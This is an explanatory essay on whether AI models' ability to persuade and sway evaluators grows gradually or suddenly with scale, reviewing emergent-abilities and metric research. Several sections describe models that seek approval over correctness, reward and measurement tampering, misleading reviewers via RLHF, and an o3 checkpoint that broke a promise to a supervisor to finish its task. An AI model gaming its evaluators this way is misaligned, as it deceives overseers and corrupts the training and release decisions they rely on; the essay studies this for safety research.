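# Gradual or sudden growth in AI systems' ability to persuade people and influence evaluators

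## Why the shape of the growth matters

Large language models are AI systems that write text, and their developers rely on judges to assess its quality. A judge can be a paid reviewer, a user picking the better of two answers, or another model. Developers use these verdicts to train models and to decide whether a finished model is ready for release. Judges make mistakes, and a persuasive enough model may be able to cause mistakes in its own favour. Researchers have not settled how that ability grows. It may rise gradually as models get larger and better trained, in which case tests on small models would give some warning of what large ones will do. Or it may stay near zero until models reach some level of size and training and then climb quickly, in which case tests on small models could find nothing until shortly before the problem is serious.

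Suppose a model answers programming questions. A reviewer spends ten minutes on each answer and approves or rejects it, and training then makes answers like the approved ones more likely. This training could produce at least two quite different models. One aims at correct code and the other at the reviewer's approval, meaning only that its answers would change if the reviewer's preferences did. As long as the reviewer catches every bug, only correct code earns approval, so the two models write the same answers and nobody could tell them apart by reading their work. Now suppose the reviewer never runs a program on very large inputs. The model that aims at correct code still fixes a crash on large inputs. The model that aims at approval gains nothing by fixing it, but could gain approval by adding a confident comment at the top of the file if that made the reviewer less careful.

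*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses a closely related case mathematically. An AI model learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. Even if the engineer is right every time, the model could learn to give either the correct label or the label the engineer would give, because both rules score perfectly on the training examples. They differ only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer. A model that reproduces the engineer's judgement is an "evaluation simulator". If the engineer makes mistakes during training, and the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, then every "robustly capable" model (one that does as well as possible under any change of circumstances) is an evaluation simulator. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't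 favour any one of several equally capable models may still produce an evaluation simulator. This second result shows that the outcome is possible but doesn't estimate how often it would happen. Both theorems concern ideally capable agents, so they don't show how a real model would become an evaluation simulator as it gradually improved.

The reviewer and the engineer are both *evaluators*, meaning people or models whose verdicts developers use to train, test or approve an AI system's output. *Evaluator influence* is the ability to change those verdicts without improving the work being judged. The confident comment is a small example. *Tampering* means using such influence, or influence over the measuring process, to get a better score than the work deserves. Some definitions are narrower. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues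 (2019) reserve "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, such as rewriting the scoring program or corrupting the feedback that trains it. They exclude merely gaming a badly designed score. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) study systems that manipulate several measurements at once to create an illusion of good results. The broad definition covers all of these cases, as well as the confident comment that lulls a reviewer.

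*REALab* (2020) points out that standard formulations of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, assume that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward. In practice, the agent and its feedback mechanism are part of the same causally connected world, so the agent may be able to influence the feedback it receives. How much influence a model has depends on the evaluator as well as the model. A model may have a lot of influence over a reviewer with three minutes and none over a reviewer with a whole day. Its influence could therefore grow overnight, with no change in the model, if a developer replaced a careful evaluator with a hasty one.

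### How ratings get into a model

In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of writing. The developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. This stage doesn't use evaluators' judgments. *Scale* is the size of this training, usually expressed as effective compute, which combines the number of parameters with the amount of data. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) says this stage creates latent capabilities that later techniques draw out.

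Everything afterwards is *post-training*. Typically, the developer first trains the model to imitate selected examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Then the model writes answers, evaluators rate them, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that were rated highly. When the evaluators are human, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evaluators' blind spots begin to matter at this stage, because the algorithm responds to their ratings and has no separate way to check whether an answer was right.

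This sort of training needs many ratings, and human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so most developers train a *reward model* to predict an evaluator's rating or reaction and use its scores instead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a human with limited time judges it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. If rhetoric sways human reviewers, it may also sway a reward model that imitates them. A language model that learns to exploit that reward model may then mislead humans too, even though no human rated its answers during that training. Developers can also deliberately train for persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations about 707 political issues to predict how much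 each turn of a conversation changes the other person's belief.

### Ability, disposition and result

In the reviewer case, the ability is evaluator influence, meaning how much the model could change a verdict if it tried. The disposition is its tendency to use that ability when nobody has asked it to. The result is the wrong work that the evaluator accepts as right, often expressed as a share of all wrong outputs, called the false positive rate. Any of these three could grow smoothly while another jumps.

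Researchers who measure AI behaviour already separate ability from disposition. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) calls what a system can do its capabilities and what it tends to do its propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system with high communication skills whose low tendency to manipulate makes it less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. A persuasion test that does not control for disposition could record a jump in ability when only disposition had changed.

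Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal, a means to reward, when it can cause some event and that event raises the reward it observes. By that definition, a model with no influence over its evaluator has no instrumental goal to tamper, but it may acquire one as soon as it gains that influence. Their causal diagrams can rule out such a goal but can't establish that it is present, so experimenters have to measure whether a given model acts on the opportunity.

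In one such measurement, disposition changed during a single training run. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader (whatever scores the model) rewards a certain behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The more the two copies differ in the grader's direction, the more the model's behaviour depends on what the grader supposedly rewards. That gap trended upwards over the run. Apollo Research, which collaborated with OpenAI on the work, gives figures in its listing *All Science Papers* for a test in which the model must break a promise to a supervisor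 to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when trained on documents in which the grader rewards task completion, and 9% when the grader rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. The gap therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78, but two checkpoints cannot show whether it grew steadily or all at once.

Results can worsen with hardly any disposition behind them. Højmark and colleagues mention a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped, a narrow habit that needs no reasoning about the reward process. Wen and colleagues found that training on ratings raised human approval but barely improved correctness, which is a bad result regardless of its cause.

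### Two curves

*Smooth scaling* is change with scale that has no jump and that one can extrapolate from smaller models. Picture a graph with training compute along the bottom, each step a tenfold increase, and the share of wrong answers approved up the side. The points climb at a steady slant. Cover the right half of the page and you could still sketch the missing part roughly where it belongs. Under *threshold emergence* the points lie along the floor for much of the width and then turn sharply upwards, and anyone who saw only the left half would have carried the flat line on to the edge. (Researchers dispute how many of the jumps reported in language models are real and how many come from the choice of metric.)

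A formula from the theory of psychological testing produces both shapes. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use it for the probability P that a system succeeds at a task:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success depends on ability. With a = 1, going from a 12% to an 88% chance of success takes four units of ability. With a = 10 it takes 0.4 of a unit, and as a approaches infinity the curve approaches a vertical step. If the task is getting a wrong answer past a particular evaluator, θ can therefore rise steadily while the success rate jumps. Whether the jump is visible also depends on how far apart the tested models are in ability. If each model is one unit more able than the last, the a = 10 curve looks like a sudden jump, but testing ten more models within that gap would show a steep slope.

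### Growth along what?

Both curves plot progress against training compute, but researchers use at least four different variables for the horizontal axis, and progress that is smooth against one can jump against another.

Growth in ability is traditionally plotted against scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* plots persuasive effect against effective compute. It defines persuasive effect as the difference in average agreement between people exposed to persuasion and a control group, in percentage points (pp) on a 0 to 100 scale. OpenAI tracks a related quantity, log-perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and the company's models started producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Log-perplexity is continuous, but OpenAI says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities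 would appear at which value.

Post-training has no natural unit, since it consists of separate stages, each of which can change how persuasive a model is without changing its size. In the *Levers* experiments, training for persuasion took a smaller model from roughly 6 pp to 9 pp, level with or above the much larger GPT-4o. On a graph of persuasiveness against compute alone, that model would sit far above the line, and a reader might mistake this for a sudden effect of scale. Some stages also contribute much more than others. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, put one model of 8 billion parameters through successive kinds of training and had 835 people read texts on ten political issues. Supervised training on persuasive arguments raised attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the stage before it. A further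 stage of training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added 0.03, which was not significant. GPT-4, with no such training, did no better than a neutral text. The null result for the pairs may partly reflect weak training, as that stage used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) a tenth of the lowest one tried in the supervised stage.

Newspapers plot AI progress by release date, which mixes together the effects of different changes in how models are built and used. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to four measures of general progress. Two straight lines fitted three of them best, with a one-off jump at the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and then a trend two to three times as fast. But developers increased both reinforcement learning and the computation spent per answer over the same few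 months, so it is impossible to tell from release dates alone which was responsible. The fourth measure showed no break, though it had only about a year of earlier data. The three that did break rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so they are a poor guide to persuasion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that OpenAI's perplexity figure hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. He also reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, but doubts that it is.

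The remaining axis is the amount of text a model produces in use. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers can let a finished model deliberate for longer, measured in tokens (the word fragments it generates) or in lines of reasoning explored, and that a smaller model can beat a larger one on hard problems if this effort is allocated well. Evaluators may also respond to length itself. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), one AI agent tried to persuade another, and its success rose almost steadily with the number of tokens in the reasoning attached to its message. Some of that gain had nothing to do with the reasoning, since replacing it with meaningless padding still gave a persuasion rate of 62.3%, and replacing it with random tokens gave 61.6%. The model's influence on its evaluator therefore grew smoothly without any change in its training.

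### Two expectations

The case for expecting smooth growth is that swaying a reviewer draws on ordinary skills, such as recalling facts, anticipating objections and writing clearly. If these skills improve a little with every increase in scale, influence should too, and the first distortions of verdicts would be small but measurable. Testing this requires models of many sizes with the same post-training and the same evaluators. The results would support smooth growth if a line fitted to the smaller models' results predicted those of the larger models to within measurement error.

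The ability to influence evaluators might grow suddenly because getting wrong work past a careful evaluator may require a model to know what the evaluator checks, produce work that passes those checks, and stay consistent under questioning. An attempt that fails at any of these fails completely, so the score would stay at its minimum until the model gained the last missing skill. Evidence for such a threshold would be flat scores across several model sizes, followed by a rise well outside what the smaller models predicted. The rise would also have to appear on a continuous metric, one that changes slightly when the model's output probabilities change slightly. It would have to remain when post-training and output length were held fixed, since a change in either could cause a jump without any increase in scale.

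Epoch AI's method suggests that researchers could fairly compare gradual and sudden growth by fitting each candidate curve to the earlier points only, then checking how well it predicts the later ones. Applying this method to influence, with model scale in place of dates, would require many models closely spaced in size, because results from two models far apart in size would fit gradual and sudden growth equally well.

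## How a choice of metric can make smooth progress look sudden

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of cases in which language models seemed to gain an ability suddenly. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph, this threshold emergence appears as a curve that stays near the level of random guessing and then rises sharply.

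One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, until the version with 13 billion parameters scored clearly above chance. Google's LaMDA models did so at 68 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues point out that the critical size is not a fixed property of the task. PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion parameters on 14 tasks where much larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA scored near chance.

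The arithmetic test comes from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Wei and colleagues sorted its tasks by the shape of their curves. Social reasoning and emotional understanding were among the five subjects with the highest share of emergent tasks, and both seem to be part of persuasion. If those jumps are real, they are a reason to expect influence over evaluators to jump too.

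Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the reported jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the models' answers.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on that step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so a model that was certain of the right token would have a loss of zero. Many experiments have found that average loss falls as a power law as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues start from there. For a model with N parameters, they write

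loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative number, so that the loss shrinks as N grows. They chose the power law for illustration, and any smooth fall would do.

Undoing the logarithm gives the chance p that the model picks the correct token:

p = exp(−loss(N))

The model's chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Suppose the model has to add two numbers and the right answer is L tokens long. Under exact match, the model gets one point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. If its chance of getting each token right doesn't depend on the others, its average score is about p^L. Another metric, token edit distance, is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its average is about L(1 − p).

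A model with a probability p of getting each token right will get a whole five-token answer right 3% of the time if p = 0.5, 17% if p = 0.7, and 59% if p = 0.9. These equal gains in p reduce the expected number of errors evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, but raise the exact-match rate by 14 percentage points and then by 42.

To see the same thing as model size increases, suppose that every tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss (a rate chosen for easy arithmetic).

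| Relative size | Loss per token | Chance of a correct token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |

A reader who saw only the first two exact-match scores would conclude that these models can't do the task, but the error counts have no flat stretch. If answers were 20 tokens long, each exact-match score would move down two rows, so the model of relative size 100 would score 0.005% and the largest 8%. Longer answers therefore delay the rise without making it steeper when model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

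The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. A missed carry, for instance, can spoil several digits at once. When errors cluster, exact-match accuracy is higher than p^L. Schaeffer and colleagues kept the approximation because its curves still look like the published jumps.

### Too few questions and too few models

Schaeffer and colleagues name two further causes, both of which make the distortion worse. One is that the test has too few questions. The lowest possible score above zero is one divided by the number of questions. The smallest model in the table gets a whole answer right about once in 22,000 attempts, so it would very probably score zero on a test of 1,000 questions, and a reader would mistake its tiny ability for none.

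The other cause is a shortage of large models. If a developer had trained only the first two models in the table and the last one, the exact-match scores would go from almost nothing to 54% in a single step. Some published jumps have similar gaps between model sizes. Wei and colleagues report that DeepMind's Gopher models did no better than chance on a test of truthfulness until the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20% above it. The next largest Gopher model in their list has 7.1 billion parameters, about a fortieth of the size. Scores could easily have risen gradually between those two sizes.

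The exact-match curve becomes predictable with enough measurement. In the table, the negative logarithm of the exact-match score halves from one model to the next, from 10 for the smallest to 5 and then 2.5. Someone who could measure those three tiny scores accurately could work out the other two. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did something very similar in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method has a model attempt the same question until it passes, up to about 100,000 times. They estimate its success rate as passes divided by attempts.

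Hu and colleagues trained models of 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The small models succeeded at rates of around 1 in 100,000, which would appear as zero on an ordinary test, and these rates improved steadily with size. From the smaller models, they predicted the largest model's score on a programming test to within 0.05% before they trained it. Performance at naming a film from a string of emoji, a standard example of an emergent ability, also improved steadily once they could measure the small scores. On some tasks, though, improvement sped up more than the formula allows.

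Hu and colleagues accept the point about too few questions but reject the point about metrics. They argue that people care about whether the program runs or the sum is right, and that a smooth curve on some other metric does not explain why success by that standard rises suddenly. They are right about what people care about, but the derivation does explain the sudden rise in exact match, since p^L stays close to zero until p is fairly high.

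Hu and colleagues' method could in principle measure a small model's influence over an evaluator. A researcher would count how many wrong answers the model has to write before the evaluator approves one. Hu and colleagues allow for something like this, since a "pass" in their method can mean that a judge prefers the model's answer to another. But the method works only if random output almost never passes, which is why they exclude multiple-choice tests. If a hasty reviewer approved a tenth of all wrong answers, whoever wrote them, an improvement of 1 in 100,000 could not be detected.

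### Rescoring the evidence

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3, because anyone could query it. They had the four available sizes of the model, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they scored the outputs by exact match, performance showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the jump disappeared and performance improved steadily from one model to the next. This is strong evidence that the metric mattered, because nothing else had changed. The evidence that the underlying progress was smooth is weaker, since there were only four models and the largest was 26 times the size of the next.

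They then kept exact match and generated more questions. Every model scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. Scores also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

Most of the other models with reported jumps were private, so the researchers used published BIG-Bench results for them. They looked for jumps using an "emergence score", the total change in performance divided by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. If five models score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 50, the typical step is 1 and the emergence score is 50. If they climb from 0 to 50 in equal steps of 12.5, the emergence score is 4. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice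 grade gives a point if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability.

The 92% figure would be more informative with a base rate, because if most tasks use a metric, most of the jumps will appear under it even if it did nothing to create them. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and that the jumps didn't appear under the other metrics. They also warn that some jumps may be flukes. BIG-Bench offers at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (their own total of about a million is too high). A search through that many curves will probably find a few that jump by chance.

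BIG-Bench had published LaMDA's outputs, so the researchers could rescore them. When they switched from multiple-choice grade to the Brier score on the tasks where LaMDA had jumped, the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability on the correct option. Suppose four models of increasing size put probabilities of 0.44, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.56 on the correct option. Their multiple-choice grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, improve steadily from 0.31 to 0.27, 0.23 and 0.19. The same arithmetic applies to a model that judges other models' work and reports whichever verdict is more likely. If its probability of approving a certain wrong answer rises from 0.48 to 0.52, its verdict changes from rejection to approval.

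Finally, the researchers tried to produce jumps on purpose. They tested image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden leaps in them. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and rebuild it, on small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the pictures rebuilt with an error below a cutoff, the count rose suddenly for certain cutoffs. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can make smooth progress look like a jump. The evidence on whether this happened in any particular language model comes from the GPT-3 and LaMDA results.

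### The general case

Exact match and multiple-choice grade are both examples of a wider pattern. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes it with a latent score, a continuous quantity underneath the reported result. Let Z_s be the latent score of a model at scale s, and let τ be the pass mark. A pass/fail benchmark reports

A_s = P(Z_s > τ)

which is the probability that the latent score exceeds the pass mark. In the simplest case the latent score is a single number that rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in scale. It passes τ without any change of pace, and at that moment the benchmark flips from 0 to 1.

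Usually, though, a model does better on some questions than on others, so its latent scores are spread out. The wider the spread, the more gently A_s rises. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a version of this formula from psychological testing, in which θ is the average latent score, b is the pass mark, and a large value of a means that the scores are close to their average. An average over many questions therefore jumps only if the model's scores on them cross the pass mark at about the same scale. For example, as a persuader gradually improves, fifty reviewers with different standards might approve its wrong answers at a gradually rising rate, whereas one automated judge with a fixed standard could switch from rejecting nearly all of them to approving nearly all of them.

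Zhao points out that mixing different kinds of question can also create a jump. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. From a small model to a medium one, accuracy falls from 60% to 40% on the easy half and rises from 0% to 20% on the hard half, so the overall score stays at 30%. From the medium model to a large one, accuracy stays at 40% on the easy half and rises to 60% on the hard half, so the overall score jumps to 50%, even though accuracy on the hard questions improved at both steps. Zhao concludes that anyone claiming emergence has to specify the series of models, the mix of questions and the scoring rule. For claims about influence over evaluators, they also have to specify the evaluator.

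Alpay and Alakkad (2026) prove in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* that a pass/fail score can jump even when a model's confidence rises in arbitrarily small steps, while a continuous metric changes only a little if the steps are small enough. In their example, confidence at scale λ is 1 − 1/λ and the pass mark is 0.9. Going from λ = 9 to λ = 10 raises confidence from 0.889 to 0.900, about one percentage point, but the score goes from 0 to 1.

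They also work out how much more scale a model needs to pass when an answer has k parts that must all be right. If the chance of an error on each part shrinks in proportion to λ^(−α), with α positive this time, the scale that guarantees a pass grows by a factor of k^(1/α). This factor is larger when errors fall more slowly with scale. If a tenfold increase in scale halves the errors, as it halves the loss in the table above, an answer with four parts needs about 100 times the scale of an answer with one.

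Alpay and Alakkad's experiment on real models is less convincing than their proofs. They gave nine language models six problems that each required two correct numbers. Eight of the models solved none, and the ninth solved all six. Alpay and Alakkad attribute this jump to the scoring rule, because a score with partial credit rose gradually among the weaker models. But the highest partial-credit score among those eight was only 1 out of 6, compared with 6 out of 6 for the ninth, so most of the jump remains. The models also came from several developers and differed in much more than size. The model that solved all six problems had 14 billion parameters, fewer than some of the models that solved none.

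### How far the argument goes

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022 and called it incomplete at best. One reason was that many of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get exactly right. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good reply, since multiple-choice grade has its own threshold. Another reason was that on three tasks where the model writes its answer, the jump still appeared under metrics that give partial credit. Two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, measure how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues ran simulations in which both fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, for example from 5% to 10%, so giving partial credit doesn't guarantee that a metric is smooth. This reply doesn't cover BLEURT, a trained scoring model that Wei and colleagues also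 used.

Both groups agree that small models were improving in a way the headline metric could not show. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were no better than chance. However, on the three tasks with written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply, and no change of scoring rule explains that.

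The tests show that many reported jumps depend on the metric, and that the same outputs can look sudden or gradual depending on how a researcher scores them. They don't rule out real jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues say so in both versions of their paper, although they changed their minds about how much the metric explains. In the May 2023 preprint, they called metric choice "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allowed that others might be genuinely abrupt. The later wording fits their evidence much better, because they could rescore the outputs of only two families of language models. They note that they had no access to PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, three others with reported jumps.

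They also caution that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they knew of no study measuring whether human judgement itself has thresholds. This caveat bears directly on evaluators. A researcher testing arithmetic can choose between exact match and edit distance, but a developer who trains on the verdicts of reviewers who can only approve or reject has no such choice. If approvals jump, the training signal jumps with them. Researchers studying influence would therefore do better to record something finer than the verdict wherever possible, such as a reviewer's confidence from 0 to 100 or a judge model's probability of approval. Persuasive effect is already a measure of this kind.

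The derivation's first step is its weakest. Experiments support a smooth power law for loss averaged over huge amounts of varied text, but the formula applies it to the few tokens that make up the answer to one task. Those tokens are a tiny part of the average, so the loss on them could drop suddenly at some size without visibly changing the overall curve. Then p itself would jump, and so would edit distance, the Brier score and every other continuous metric. This seems to happen sometimes. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not all.

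## Jumps that remain when the metric is continuous

The metric argument holds only where a model's chance of producing each correct token rises smoothly as the model grows. Critics soon doubted that it always does. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said that some jumps remain under continuous metrics and on single-step tasks, so "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the argument gave no way to predict which metrics would show a jump, so the abilities were still unpredictable.

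Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, criticize the rescoring of GPT-3 by edit distance. A model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is wrong by 7,000, but its edit distance from the right answer, 9724, is only one. This makes edit distance a poor test of whether a model can add, but it matters less for testing whether the model was changing gradually, which is what Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo wanted to know. Berti and colleagues also note that GPT-3's accuracy with extra test questions looked smooth partly because the vertical axis was logarithmic. On some sums, accuracy still went from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model. The search through BIG-Bench counted a curve as emergent only if its emergence score passed 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, so it isn't surprising that so few metrics qualified.

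All of this is an argument about old results from a handful of models. Newer experiments test the assumption about p directly.

### The same training, many times over

A model's parameters start at random values, and it sees its training examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so repeating the training with a different seed produces a different model. Training is expensive, so most researchers train one model of each size and never see how much the results vary from seed to seed.

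Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on two tasks. In one, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. In the other, they learned to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. The researchers trained each model size with 200 random seeds on addition and 250 on counting. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, with some doing well on the longer problems, others failing, and few in between.

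Suppose that failed training runs score 0% and successful ones score 90%, and that the chance of success rises across five model sizes from 10% to 30%, 45%, 60% and 80%. The average score then rises gradually, from 9% to 27%, 41%, 54% and 72%. But the most common score is 0% at the first three sizes and 90% at the last two. Someone who trained one model of each size would probably see a jump, and its position would depend partly on luck.

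The real results looked much like this. The most common accuracy jumped at a particular size, while the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. By choosing seeds, Zhao and colleagues could get either a sudden jump or a nearly straight line from models with identical data and settings. On the counting task, making the network wider lowered average accuracy over part of the range because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

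They then replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token in the answer, and still found the two clusters.

Repeating the experiment with full-sized language models would have cost far too much, so the researchers took two open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them again. The training text mixed news articles with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects. They describe 80 resets per mixture, though their appendix gives 20 for the larger model. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, most copies of the smaller model scored near 0%. At 10%, they split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. The larger model reached that level consistently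 with the 10% mixture. The split in the smaller model also appeared in its loss on the exam questions, where a statistical test for more than one cluster was significant at p < 0.001. The distribution of its loss on the general training text had a single smooth peak.

A model that guesses on MMLU scores 25%, so most of the gap between these clusters reflects whether a model had relearned to answer in the required format. This is a basic ability, and resetting two layers differs from training from scratch. But the experiment shows that models with nearly the same overall loss can perform very differently on one task, which was the weak point in the metric argument.

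A third experiment, by Zhao and colleagues, is closer to the problem of evaluators. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules equally well. One rule moved the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other, which is correct in English, moved the main auxiliary verb. With six layers, most of the 80 runs followed the correct rule on every sentence where the rules gave different answers, and some followed the wrong rule every time. With three layers, the runs clustered around 70% correct, applying neither rule consistently. The engineer's labels in Friedl and colleagues' analysis are ambiguous in a similar way, since they fit both a model that aims at correct work and one that aims at approval. If large models behave like these small ones, two runs of the same training could produce one of each.

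### Finding the jump inside the model

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes in a model when an ability appears. They used the Pythia models, a public family with copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated list. Given the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, the model should predict 9.

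All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between seeds. The probability of the correct token stayed very small for much of training and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. This probability is the p in the formula for exact match, so the first premise of the metric argument fails in this case.

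The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on when predicting the next one. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one focused on the previous token and another on the token to copy. When Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy of the model saved just before it, most of the new ability appeared at once. In a separate experiment on an artificial task, they pushed every head towards the right pattern from the start, and the network learned smoothly and almost immediately, so the delay in ordinary training came from having to find the pattern.

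These tasks are very simple, and the researchers mostly tested each with a single prompt. Their artificial task suggests how such jumps could coexist with a smooth overall loss. The network's loss on that task fell in steps, and each step came when the network learned one row of a 16-row rule. If a language model learns thousands of such pieces at different times, its total loss will look smooth even though it learns each piece suddenly.

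Berti and colleagues describe two further studies that seem to disagree. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that the number of facts a model memorised jumped suddenly, both as the model grew and as the share of biographies rose. Below a critical share, the model learned almost nothing from the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The jumps also appeared in the loss, which is continuous. Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of models from a public leaderboard on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any. But those models came from many developers, who used different data and training methods. If each family of models jumped at a different size, the average across families would still rise gradually, so the leaderboard results don't rule out jumps within a family.

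### Too small to do it at all

A model may also be unable to learn a task because it has too few layers. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied puzzles such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", in which the model has to follow a chain of references to reach the answer. Under two simplifying assumptions, Muşat proves that a chain of D steps needs at least

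log₃(2D)

layers. The assumptions are that one position in the text can attend to another only if they already share some information, and that it then receives everything the other position holds. In each layer a position can then at most triple the stretch of the chain it has information about. A chain of one step needs at least one layer, two steps need two, five need three, and fourteen need four.

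Muşat calls this a very strong counterargument to the claim that emergence is a mirage, since a network with too few layers can't solve the puzzle under any metric. But it is a limited explanation of jumps in large models. Under the bound, ten layers could be enough for a chain of more than 29,000 steps, and large language models have many more layers. The bound also assumes that the model must answer immediately, but a model that writes out its intermediate steps can follow the chain one link at a time.

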